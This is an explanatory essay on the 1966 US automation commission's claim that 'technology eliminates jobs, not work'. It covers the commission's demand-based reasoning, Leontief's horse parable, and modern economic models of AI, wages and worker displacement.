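# "Technology eliminates jobs, not work": the 1966 US automation commission's argument

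## What the commission said and how it reasoned

In February 1966, the US National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress wrote that "the basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work" (*Technology and the American Economy*, p. 9). The fourteen-member government commission, chaired by the economist Howard R. Bowen, had spent a year asking whether machines had caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. It concluded that new technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, while total spending in the economy mostly determined how many people were out of work. In the line after that quotation, the commission added the condition that economic policy had to keep spending growing as fast as the country's capacity to produce.

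### Why there was a commission

When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3 percent of the American civilian labour force was unemployed. The rate then rose and fell with the business cycle, but at each peak of the cycle, when unemployment should have been lowest, it was higher than at the previous one. By 1961 it was near 7 percent.

Economists had two rival explanations for unemployment. One was that it had become "structural", meaning that the available workers no longer matched the ones employers wanted, perhaps because machines were taking over the simpler tasks. The other was that people, firms and government were together spending too little. At least one member of the commission, Robert Solow, had a firm view before he joined. In 1961, as an economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, he had to choose between the two explanations. He told Princeton University's Industrial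 Relations Section, in its oral-history podcast *The Work Goes On* (2023), that this was almost the first chore he got there. He went quickly through what labour market data he could find and decided that structural unemployment existed but that nothing indicated it had worsened in recent years. In a July 1962 article, which Technology Review later excerpted as Solow's *52 Years Ago* (2014), he listed automation among the much-discussed problems that did not seem real to him.

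Proposals for a commission reached Congress in 1963. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), a volume of hearings from the US Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, reprints a resolution that Senator Jacob Javits introduced in July 1963. He proposed that a commission establish, among other things, how the general level of unemployment related to the particular effects of technological progress on employment. His proposal therefore already contained the distinction at the centre of page 9. President Lyndon B. Johnson made his own request on 9 March 1964. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), he wrote of "dislocations, loss of jobs, and the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty".

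Thirteen days later he received a much more alarming memorandum from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 26 that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. The signers argued that combining computers with self-regulating machines, which they called cybernation, let the economy produce almost without limit while using less and less human labour. Because most people depend on a job for the money to buy things, displaced workers would buy less, other workers would lose their jobs in turn, and a permanent jobless class would form even though goods were plentiful. The signers knew a commission was planned and commended its spirit, but predicted that such tactics would fall short.

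In *Public Law 88-444*, which Johnson signed on 19 August 1964, Congress asked the commission to assess the pace of technological change, forecast the job displacement likely over ten years, and make recommendations for government. The members had to come from outside government, with at least four drawn equally from labour and management. Johnson appointed them in December. The union members were Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers, Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers and Albert Hayes of the Machinists. The business members were Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments and Philip Sporn of American Electric Power. Whitney Young, who ran the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, was also a member, and the academics included Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Watson, who replaced a member who had died, dissociated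 himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM made and sold them.

Unemployment, the problem the commission was studying, fell from 5.1 percent when the law creating it passed to 4.0 percent when the commission finished its report.

### The paragraph on page 9

The sentence comes near the end of a paragraph in chapter 2 on the causes of unemployment. The commission separates the general level of unemployment from the displacement of particular workers at particular times and places. It argues that the general level stayed high after the Korean war because total demand (all spending on the economy's goods and services) grew too slowly to keep up with both rising output per man-hour and a growing labour force. It denies that faster technological progress was the cause. It does consider technology a major cause of displacement, and of temporary unemployment for the people displaced.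 In its account, technology helps determine which places, industries and people unemployment hits, but demand is "by far the most important factor" in how many people it hits, how long they stay out of work, and how hard newcomers find it to get a first job.

The commission then states that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It says economic policy must continuously match increases in productive potential with increases in purchasing power and demand. Otherwise, it warns, the potential "runs to waste in idle capacity, unemployment, and deprivation."

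Here, a job is a paid position held by a particular worker at a particular employer and place. Work is the paid employment available in the economy as a whole. Displacement is the loss of a particular job through technological or other economic change, whether or not total employment falls. The commission did not state these definitions, but its paragraph depends on them. "Work" could also mean useful things left to do, as it does elsewhere in the report, where the commission recommends public service jobs in parks, hospitals and schools and writes of "the work that needs doing". With that meaning, the sentence would be nearly impossible to refute, since even a country in a deep depression still has slums to clear. But page 9 is about how many people are unemployed, and there the commission was making the riskier claim that paid employment need not run out.

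The commission rejected technological unemployment as an explanation of the 1950s. The term means lasting joblessness that arises when machines replace labour faster than new employment appears. The commission did not deny that machines put people out of their jobs.

The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Technology raises output per man-hour, so a given amount of output needs less labour.
2. Total employment therefore holds up only if output grows fast enough to offset the saving.
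3. Total demand determines how fast output grows.
4. Government policy can manage total demand.

If all four hold, technology can destroy any number of jobs without shrinking total employment, provided that the government does its part. "Basic fact" is a strong label for a conclusion that depends on government action. Elsewhere, the commission said bluntly that if unemployment crept upward in future, it would be "the fault of public policy".

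The commission measured productivity as output per man-hour, the year's final output of goods and services divided by the hours worked to produce it. It warned that this was only an indirect measure of technology, because better schooling, better health and more equipment also raise output per man-hour. In the private economy, productivity had grown about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and about 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the difference came from farming, and without agriculture the growth rate rose from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. The commission accepted that technical change had sped up, but it found no sharp break and no reason to expect one within ten years. At 3 percent a year, the product of an hour's labour still doubles in about 24 years, which the commission thought was fast enough to explain why people felt that everything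 was changing.

The postwar record also illustrates how rising output can offset labour savings. An industry with average productivity growth would have raised its output per man-hour by 81.2 percent between 1947 and 1965. If its output and working hours had stayed the same, it would have needed a little over half its old workforce. Yet total employment in the economy rose by 21.7 percent over roughly the same period, because production grew faster than productivity.

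The premise about demand and output holds while workers and factories are idle. Once they are busy, additional spending increasingly raises prices. The commission knew this and saw inflationary pressure beginning as it wrote. It argued that tolerating unnecessary unemployment was "a very costly way to police inflation".

### The arithmetic of unemployment

The claim about output can be made exact. Total employment equals total output divided by what the average worker produces in a year, and that in turn equals output per man-hour times the hours worked. Employment therefore grows at roughly the rate of output growth, minus productivity growth, plus the rate at which annual hours fall (shorter hours spread the same labour over more people). Unemployment rises when the labour force grows faster than employment. Put together:

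*yearly change in the unemployment rate ≈ labour force growth + productivity growth − fall in hours − output growth*

The commission expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9 percent a year after 1965, and output per man-hour in the whole economy, including government, to grow by about 2.8 percent. Average hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year, and the commission expected this slow decline to continue. If hours fell by 0.35 percent, the midpoint of that range, output had to grow by 1.9 + 2.8 − 0.35 = 4.35 percent a year just to keep the unemployment rate where it was. The commission put the required growth at "in excess of 4 percent".

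The commission said the American economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for any extended time. At 3.5 percent growth, the formula adds 0.85 points to the unemployment rate every year. Starting from 4 percent, the rate would pass 8 percent within five years if nothing else in the formula changed. The commission also wanted unemployment down to 3.5 percent or below by the beginning of 1967, and lowering the rate by half a point in a year would take growth of about 4.85 percent. It acknowledged that the growth required was unprecedented in American history, though not in that of other industrial countries. These figures count against reading "technology eliminates jobs, not work" as a promise that the problem will solve itself.

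The same reasoning accounts for the rise in unemployment in the 1950s. Output grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, while labour force growth rose from about 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. That fits the actual rise of a little under 0.4 points a year, which over seven years nearly doubled the rate, from 2.9 percent in 1953 to 5.6 percent at the end of 1960. A footnote adds that the figure assumes productivity would have risen no faster than it actually did. This matters because busier factories might well have raised output per man-hour, and then the extra growth needed would have been larger.

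Others made similar calculations. In April 1965, at the US Congress' hearings on the *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), Stanley Ruttenberg, the Labor Department's manpower administrator, said that growth of more than 4 percent was needed to hold unemployment steady and more than 4.75 percent to reduce it. Bell, writing in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 while he sat on the commission, put the break-even rate at 4.5 percent and noted that the economy had reached that rate in only three of the previous eight years. Even the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution calculated that national product had to rise by $30 billion a year to keep the unemployment rate from climbing. But its signers held that demand had failed to keep up in recent years and that the task would get harder every year, while the commission thought a government could achieve the necessary growth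 if it tried.

In principle, slower growth in productivity or the labour force, or a faster fall in hours, could also balance the sum. The commission called deliberately slowing productivity "utterly self-defeating", because living standards and wages depend on it. It objected less to shorter hours and earlier retirement, since Americans had always taken part of their productivity gains as free time. Wassily Leontief, reviewing the report in The New York Review of Books, thought writers had already made that point many times. But the commission favoured faster growth of output.

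### Evidence from the 1964 tax cut

The commission's argument depended on policy working, and the 1964 tax cut was a recent example. The Revenue Act of that year had left households and firms with more to spend, and unemployment had fallen while technological change continued. The commission called the economy's experience during the commission's lifetime "the best evidence" that growth could keep offsetting rising productivity and a larger labour force.

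The most telling figures concern schooling. If machines had made poorly educated workers unemployable, extra spending should have done little for them. Employers would have competed for the skilled and left the rest. In 1965 the opposite happened:

| Schooling | Unemployment rate before | Unemployment rate after | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% | 1.7 |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.7 |
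| College | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.1 |

The least educated had the highest unemployment rate to begin with and so the most room to improve, but their rate also fell most in proportion, by more than a fifth, compared with about a fifteenth for college graduates. This is good evidence against the extreme view that employers no longer had any use for the unskilled. It is weaker evidence that tax policy alone caused the fall, because new federal schemes such as the Job Corps were helping some of the same people, and military spending on Vietnam was adding to demand by the time the commission reported. The source of the spending does not matter to the claim that demand creates employment, but it matters a good deal to the claim that a peacetime government will keep demand high enough year after year, which one expansion could not settle. The commission itself called the evidence on whether new jobs were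 moving beyond the reach of people losing old ones "at best fragmentary".

Bell gave the example of Detroit, the usual setting for stories about automated factories. He reported that new demand for cars had pushed unemployment there below the national average.

The commission explained why the least educated gained most by comparing the labour market to a gigantic "shapeup", the old dockside practice in which men gathered each morning and a foreman picked his crew. Workers line up in order of their attractiveness to employers, who start at the front and hire as many as they need. Employers may rank people by ability, or by what the commission called "dubious standards of race, sex, or age", and they often use schooling as a rough screen whether or not the job requires it. Total demand determines how far down the line hiring goes. When demand is weak, the people left without jobs are mostly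 those at the back, and an observer who looks only at them will conclude that their lack of education causes high unemployment.

The commission argued that education explains who is unemployed, but not how many people are. Training moves a person forward in the hiring line, but unless demand grows, someone else may move back. The commission still wanted more training, partly because it made the economy more productive and partly because it let growing demand create jobs for people further back in the line before prices began to rise. It did not expect demand to create jobs for everyone, so it also recommended public jobs for people at the very back and an income floor for those who could not work.

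### Whose words these are

The page 9 sentence belongs to the commission as a whole. It appears in chapter 2, which is part of the official text. In its letter to Johnson and Congress, the commission described that text as the members' "combined judgment and general agreement", though not necessarily each member's endorsement of every detail. Crediting the sentence to Bowen personally is a mistake. He wrote the introduction at the commission's request, but according to a footnote, it is not part of the official report. The diagnosis matches what Solow had been saying since 1961, but crediting the sentence to him would be a guess.

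Members could record disagreements in signed comments. Sporn, joined by Haggerty, complained that the report undersold technology, which they credited with giving Americans the highest and most widely shared standard of living in history. Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Young and by Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, head of her own New York firm, complained that the report lacked "the tone of urgency" its subject required. Neither group disputed the reasoning on page 9 in its comment. The labour members agreed that the problems of the coming decade were economically soluble and called the obstacles "essentially political".

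The three union men, though, wanted the government to do more than the report proposed. In a later comment, which Bell and Young joined, they wrote that "the blind forces of the marketplace" could no longer cope with the problems of modern society, and that sustaining full employment would require some form of democratic national economic planning. Five of the fourteen members therefore doubted that the government yet had the means to meet the obligation the whole commission had placed on it.

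## Whether demand and human labour can be relied on

The commission's argument depended on government being able to keep demand growing, and on growing demand leading employers to hire more people. The economist Wassily Leontief doubted both assumptions in his review of the report, which The New York Review of Books published on 15 December 1966. He called the recommendations "imaginative and comprehensive" but thought the diagnosis avoided the hard questions. The events of the 1970s supported much of his doubt about demand. Economists still disagree about his other doubt, which was whether growing demand would keep creating jobs for people as machines did more and more work better and more cheaply than they could.

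### When extra spending goes into prices

Leontief objected partly to the commission's logic. If weak demand causes high unemployment and government can always raise demand, then lasting mass unemployment is always a failure of policy, whatever effect machines have. As Leontief put it, the name of the disease already indicates the cure. The commission had invited this criticism by blaming policy in advance for any future rise in unemployment.

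The reasoning is only partly circular, though. Employment falls by definition when output grows more slowly than output per worker, but that definition does not guarantee that a government can raise output by adding to spending. A government can at best influence how many dollars people spend. If spending rises by 6 percent and wages and prices absorb all of it, firms sell the same quantity of goods as before and have no reason to hire.

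Leontief expected trouble here. He wrote that the careful version of Keynesian theory requires custom, agreement or edict to fix either money wages or some of the more important prices. The Council of Economic Advisers had tried to meet this requirement in 1962 with voluntary "guideposts", and the president had been urging that wages rise by no more than 3.2 percent in any industry. Many new union contracts far exceeded that. Leontief also saw the opposite danger, that a budget surplus meant to stop inflation might put people out of work.

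He went too far in saying that the report did not even raise these questions. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress did discuss inflation, and it offered training as a partial remedy. It also called for "effective means of combatting other causes of inflation", but didn't say what those means were.

The commission's projection for 1975 gives a rough test of its argument. At the commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million people would have jobs that year, 18.3 million more than in 1964. The Bureau assumed 3 percent unemployment, and the commission had told it to assume that neither the public nor officials would "allow a recurrence of slow growth of demand".

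The Bureau's annual averages for 1975 show 85.8 million people employed and 8.5 percent of the labour force unemployed. The employment projection was only about 3 percent too high, and part of that gap arose because the Bureau had since stopped counting workers aged 14 and 15. Nonfarm payrolls were slightly above the projection, at about 77 million jobs against 75.9 million. The unemployment assumption was much less accurate, partly because more people wanted work than the projection implied (a labour force of 93.8 million rather than 91.4 million).

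The pattern of spending in 1974 and 1975 looks much like what Leontief had warned of. Americans' dollar spending rose by over 8 percent in each year, yet the quantity of goods and services produced fell slightly both times. Consumer prices rose by about 11 percent and then 9 percent. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, so government overspending was not the only cause. But policymakers now had to choose between more spending, which risked feeding inflation, and less, which risked deepening the recession. The commission had hoped training would make that choice less harsh.

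None of this suggests that machines were driving people out of work. If they had been, output per hour should have surged, but it fell in 1974 and grew much more slowly for the rest of the decade than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Total output grew by roughly 3 percent a year between 1965 and 1975. At that rate, by the commission's arithmetic, the unemployment rate would have risen by more than ten points if productivity, hours and the labour force had moved as it expected. The actual rise was about four points, largely because productivity grew more slowly than expected. The 1970s therefore provide little evidence of technological unemployment, but they do give good reason not to take demand management for granted. They also don't show what happens when machines improve very fast, because the growth in output per hour was too slow for that.

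### A horse commission in 1907

Even perfect control of demand would not have satisfied Leontief. In The New York Review of Books, he asked readers to set people aside and consider horses. The number of horses in the United States had risen until 1910, when about twenty million were at work. Judging by the output of oats per head, their standard of living had been rising too. The average farm animal's working hours fell from 1,846 in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920.

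Leontief imagined a National (Horse) Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress meeting in 1907, when a few cars were on the roads but tractors had not yet appeared. Its staff would have noted the long growth in horse employment and calculated how much demand had to rise to employ the next generation of horses. They might have predicted especially good prospects in agriculture. Ten years later, if horses could vote, the government would probably have cut taxes and spent more. Farm output per horse would have soared, because output was rising while horses were leaving the farms, and horses would have cited those figures when asking for more oats. But making horses more expensive would only have sped up the switch to tractors. "No amount of deficit spending could have delayed a sad ending," Leontief wrote. By 1960 the horse population had fallen by 85 percent, according to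 *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

The commission treated productivity growth as a fairly steady rate that demand had to grow faster than. The parable challenges that assumption. Horse employment equals total output divided by output per horse, just as with people, and that equation held even as horse employment fell. It stopped being useful because trucks met the extra demand for haulage, so output per horse rose along with total output. Once a machine can do a whole job more cheaply, employers meet extra demand by buying more machines instead of hiring more workers.

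The commission can fairly be defended on the grounds that its remit covered only ten years, and Bowen writes in the introduction that it did not attempt to deal with the distant future. The commission estimated that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps five more to have a large economic effect, so anything that would matter by 1975 should already have been visible. A similar commission forecasting demand for horses in 1907 would not have been badly wrong over ten years, since by Leontief's account the decline after 1910 was slow at first. This defence does not extend to people who quote "technology eliminates jobs, not work" as a law with no time limit.

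Leontief also wrongly accused the commission of meticulously avoiding the term "technological unemployment", which appears in the opening paragraph of chapter 2.

He cited as his authority the English economist David Ricardo, who had first believed that machinery benefits everyone by making goods cheaper. In the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, Ricardo said he still believed this about landlords and capitalists, but now thought that substituting machinery for labour was "often very injurious" to workers. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his men produce the food and other necessities that those wages buy. One year he sets half of the men to building a machine. His total capital is unchanged and he still makes his £2,000 profit, but much of the capital is now a machine instead of food. He can pay only £5,500 in wages the next year, so he has to dismiss the men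 he can no longer pay.

Ricardo's mechanism differs from the horse parable. His workers suffer because building the machine uses up what would have paid their wages, though he allowed that later saving out of higher profits could make up some of the loss. Leontief took from him the general point that a country can get richer while its workers get poorer. Leontief argued that the real issue was how national income is divided between people who work for hire and people who own plants, land and other resources. He noted that any horses that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered long after the last draft animal lost its job.

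### What people have that horses lacked

Unlike horses, people own stocks and bonds, and they vote. Leontief agreed, and said that what happened to horses would "under no circumstances" be allowed to happen to human beings. He thought the minimum income that the commission wanted Congress to study could by itself offset any loss in labour's share of income. These are reasons to think people's incomes can be protected, but they don't show that employers will keep needing people, which is what the commission had claimed.

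Herbert Simon, a social scientist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, published *The Shape of Automation* in 1965, before both the report and Leontief's review. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, answering the economist Robert Heilbroner, he pointed out that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical advance. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how much employment there is. Someone could have made much the same argument about horses in 1907, so the record alone can't settle the matter, though it has held up since Simon wrote. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, when Leontief's fears seemed to be coming true, and has generally stayed far below that since.

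Simon also had a theoretical argument, which Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs from the book. An economy makes a single good from labour and capital, and people can either consume the good or save it as capital. Competition pushes the cost of making a unit down to its price, which is 1:

*w·a + (1 + r)·b = 1*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *a* the hours of labour per unit, *r* the interest rate and *b* the capital per unit. If a unit takes half an hour of labour and 0.4 units of capital, and interest is 10 percent, capital costs 0.44 including interest. That leaves 0.56 for half an hour's work, so the wage is 1.12 units an hour. Suppose a new method needs only a quarter of an hour of labour but 0.6 units of capital. Capital then costs 0.66, which leaves 0.34 for a quarter of an hour's work, so the wage rises to 1.36 even though each unit takes half as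 much labour. Workers would earn less an hour than before only if demand for capital pushed the interest rate above 20 percent.

Economists later rediscovered this. Digitopoly reports that Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed, in a model with many goods and several types of worker, that new technology is unlikely to lower everyone's wages, and that average wages rise if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. In a comment on the same page, the economist Ben Moll says the result does not hold in his work with two colleagues, which assumes that saving does not expand freely to meet the demand for capital.

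Workers gain in Simon's equation because labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of. A machine that can do the entire job removes that advantage, so the equation does not show that workers would still gain from such machines.

### Comparative advantage and the wage it leaves

Simon's other argument was comparative advantage, Ricardo's principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if the other party is better at everything. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* paraphrases him as saying that people and machines can both be fully employed regardless of their relative productivity. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes a 1960 passage in which Simon said people kept the greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in having legs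 that could carry all this over rough terrain. Langlois added that building narrow machines would continue to make economic sense, which would leave judgement to people. General-purpose AI models directly challenge that prediction and Simon's claim about flexible problem-solving.

Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to do, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. Suppose a machine does in half an hour what a person does in an hour. An employer can always rent the machine for half an hour instead, so the person's hourly wage cannot exceed half the machine's hourly cost. That limit is $10 if the machine costs $20 an hour, but only $1 if it costs $2. If the machine needs only six minutes to match an hour of the person's bookkeeping, the limit for bookkeeping is a tenth of the machine's hourly cost. The person can therefore earn more in the first job, but a cheaper machine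 lowers the limit in both.

The principle therefore protects human labour most when machines are scarce. *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* gives the example of a farmer who owns oxen. If tractors were in short supply, they would go to the most valuable jobs and the oxen would get the rest. In practice the farmer can buy as many tractors as the work requires. In a passage reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2017), Leontief later used his horse analogy to argue that cutting wages can delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses, but rations can only be cut so far, while tractors can keep improving.

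A $1 wage might be enough to live on if cheap machines also cut other prices by nine-tenths, because $1 would then buy what $10 did before. But rent and the prices of other things that depend on scarce land may not fall as much. Whether people can live on their wages then depends on what stays scarce, and recent models differ on that.

### Models of automation and AI

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a set of tasks. Automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, while other innovations create new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage. With the amount of capital and the technology held fixed, automation lowers employment and labour's share of income, and may lower wages. New tasks have the opposite effects. In the full model, capital accumulates and researchers choose which kind of innovation to pursue.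 Automation makes labour cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and new tasks more profitable, so the two kinds of innovation can stay in balance. But if capital is cheap enough relative to labour, machines eventually do every task. The commission's claim that technology eliminates jobs, not work, therefore holds in the first long-run outcome but not the second, and demand management does not determine which occurs.

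A falling labour share need not mean falling wages. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share, so if the share drops from 60 to 55 percent, wages still rise as long as output per worker grows by more than about 9 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, assume competition and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and find that wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages there. They also attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. These findings are encouraging about the next stage of automation, but wages may not keep rising as automation continues, because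 the same result implies that they start to fall once the share drops below the wage-maximising level.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a different way. It finds that, with hours of work and ordinary capital held fixed, more AI lowers labour's share of income if firms can easily substitute AI for labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1) and raises it if they can't. The wage has a separate threshold, so it can rise while labour's share falls.

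Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the extreme case. He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without bound. He also assumes that markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant, and computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth stalls, from "supplementary" work, which need not expand for the economy to keep growing. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and live performance might be supplementary. In the model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

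Comparative advantage doesn't keep computers out of bottleneck tasks. A growing economy needs more of every such task, and the number of people is fixed, so computers have to take on some of the work in all of them. Restrepo compares this to trade between a small country and a huge one, where the huge country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If an hour of someone's most computer-intensive work takes 100 units of computing power, and each unit could produce 20 cents' worth of goods elsewhere, the wage is at most $20. That limit stays the same when the economy is a thousand times larger. Unlike the machine in the $2 example, computing power never becomes almost worthless in this model, because it always has another productive use. But labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites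 an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, against 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, eight billion people would add less than one part in 10^26 to that capacity. He puts today's capacity at 10^21, still far less than that of eight billion brains.

Total wages still don't fall below their level before automation. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce as people did before. If they could earn more there, an efficient economy would already have moved them. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI firms will pay more for, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand such resources. The result covers only total wages, so a particular worker's wage can fall. If better algorithms arrive suddenly while computing power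 is plentiful, a worker's wage drops as soon as the last task suited to their skill is automated.

The model is less informative about employment than it seems, because it assumes full employment rather than demonstrating it. The number of workers is fixed, and wages adjust until all of them are employed. The model leaves out people who refuse a very low wage or whom a minimum wage prices out of work. This kind of model does not address the commission's question about how many people would be unemployed.

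Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers will gain. Restrepo's guarantee compares full automation with none, but today's workers would start from partial automation and could end up worse off than they are now. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing so freely, since chips have been improving more slowly. The wage ceiling stays high where machines stay expensive, and they cite a computer vision analysis that found people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

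*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) questions a different assumption, that AI is simply a kind of capital. In its model, people produce the AI, so better AI moves workers between industries and changes their relative pay. How much each group of workers gains depends on how much the economy spends on AI and how heavily AI production relies on workers whose skills complement AI. As long as making machines takes human labour, part of what employers spend on machines pays wages, though not necessarily to the people the machines replaced.

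Leontief had counted on votes to keep people from being displaced as horses were. Thompson and colleagues are less sure of that protection, because the owners of AI systems might become rich enough to hold overwhelming political power. Workers might then be denied even the market wages they earn in Restrepo's model.

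## What displacement costs workers and places

A country can keep nearly everyone in work while millions of people lose one job and search for another. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress illustrated this with figures for 1964. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time that year, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point, for an average of about 14 weeks each. Some were new to the labour force and some were on temporary layoff. Between a third and a half, or roughly 5 to 7 million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely.

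Falling employment in an industry isn't a reliable measure of displacement. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if enough workers retire or leave. But some people quit because they expect a layoff, and no statistic includes them among the displaced. The commission admitted that it had no good measure of the distress displacement caused, which depended on how hard the next job was to find, where it was and how good it was.

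### What a displaced worker stood to lose

The commission wrote that even "under the best of circumstances" displaced workers would probably take a pay cut and lose the rights they had built up in their old jobs. Those rights mattered a great deal because American workers got most of their benefits from employers rather than by law. Almost every union contract protected workers from layoffs according to length of service. Someone with twenty years at one plant would start at the bottom of the seniority list at the next and be among the first laid off in a slump.

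About 25 million workers belonged to private pension plans, but some 40 percent of them were in plans without vesting, the right to keep an earned pension after leaving the firm. Displaced workers in these plans could lose their pensions, which the commission thought particularly serious because nobody can work those years again. Displaced workers also lost holiday entitlements and group life and health insurance, and individual policies to replace the insurance could be too expensive.

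A worker who had to move might also lose money on a house, since houses are hard to sell in a town where jobs are disappearing. Firms often covered such losses for the managers, engineers and scientists they transferred, but seldom for industrial workers. Unemployment insurance replaced only about 35 percent of former earnings on average, compared with more than half in most of the western European countries the commission's researcher studied. The United States was the only industrialised country that let large plants close without notice.

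### Farms, coalfields and railway towns

The commission called the displacement from farming the most profound. After the war, output per man-hour on farms grew by 5.7 percent a year, while farm output grew by only 1.4 percent. At those rates, farms needed about half as many hours of labour in 1964 as in 1947. The average farm worker's year also became about 11 percent shorter, which spread the remaining hours over more people. Together, these changes imply a fall of about 44 percent in the number of workers. The number fell by 42 percent, from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, while total employment rose by more than a fifth.

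Farming is a good example of technology eliminating jobs while work grew elsewhere, but not everyone who left the farms got that work. The commission said those with a good education had entered a productive new life, but too many others, with poor schooling and no skills needed in cities, had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

Coal-mining employment fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954. The commission attributed Appalachia's troubles partly to better mining equipment and partly to competition from oil and gas. Philip Sporn, the electricity executive on the commission, thought technology had contributed much less. He believed people had switched to more convenient fuels as they became richer, and that new technology had since cut coal's costs and helped the industry grow by about 25 percent in four years. But an industry that recovers by using less labour may not rehire many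 miners.

The commission also described towns whose main business was repairing steam locomotives. When railways switched to diesel, those towns lost their economic base. Steam and diesel had run side by side for at least 30 years, but even a slow national transition could ruin a town that depended on one trade. The commission thought adjustment was hardest in such places, where many people with narrow skills lost their jobs together and no other employer was nearby.

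### How discrimination added to the losses

Black workers who lost southern farm work to machines reached the cities when slow growth had made jobs scarce and factories needed fewer semi-skilled workers. Discrimination narrowed their choices further. The commission reported that some unions admitted hardly any Black members, which shut Black workers out of apprenticeships and many skilled jobs, and that too many employers kept them out of management training. In 1964, unemployment was 9.8 percent among nonwhite workers, about twice the white rate.

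Distance was another barrier. Before the 1965 riots in Los Angeles, one member of the commission had sent students from the centre of Watts, a mostly Black district, to job sites around the city by public transport. Most trips took at least an hour and a half each way. The students could not reach one important employment area by the start of work.

The commission warned that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the general rate, or over 15 percent if general unemployment was 3 percent, as it assumed. Black unemployment in 1975 was 14.8 percent, but that was only about 1.7 times the general rate, because the recession had raised unemployment for everyone. Black workers had moved into better occupations faster than the worst projection assumed, but weak total demand still left their unemployment rate close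 to the projected 15 percent.

### Who should pay for change

The commission thought that a dynamic economy would constantly displace workers, and that its benefits justified this. But it argued that because society gains from the flexibility that displaces people, society must make sure that other opportunities exist and that "blameless individuals do not bear excessive costs". Suppose a new machine saves a million customers $10 a year each but costs a thousand workers $5,000 a year each. The customers gain $10 million and the workers lose $5 million, so the customers could compensate the workers in full and still be better off.

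The commission also had a practical reason for helping displaced workers, since people who expect to lose from progress tend to resist it. It noted that the exact cause of displacement may not matter to the person who loses the job. A miner needs the same help whether he lost his job to a cutting machine or an oil furnace, so the commission saw no need to settle arguments like the one about Appalachia before helping.

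The commission's largest specific proposal was to create about 500,000 public service jobs for the people employers were least likely to hire, at an initial cost of perhaps $2 billion, or $4,000 a job. The programme would have employed about one-eighth of the average number of people unemployed in 1964. The commission thought there was enough useful low-skilled public work for ten times as many people as the programme would employ.

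The commission also asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance, under which the Treasury would pay families below some income level. Existing welfare usually cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar earned, so the new allowance was to fall more slowly than earnings rose. Estimates of the cost ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending mainly on how high the minimum income was set.

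Other proposals would have helped people find and reach jobs. The commission wanted a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, a federal takeover of the state employment services, and permanent help with moving costs. It didn't expect too much from relocation, because fear of the unknown probably kept more people at home than the cost of moving did.

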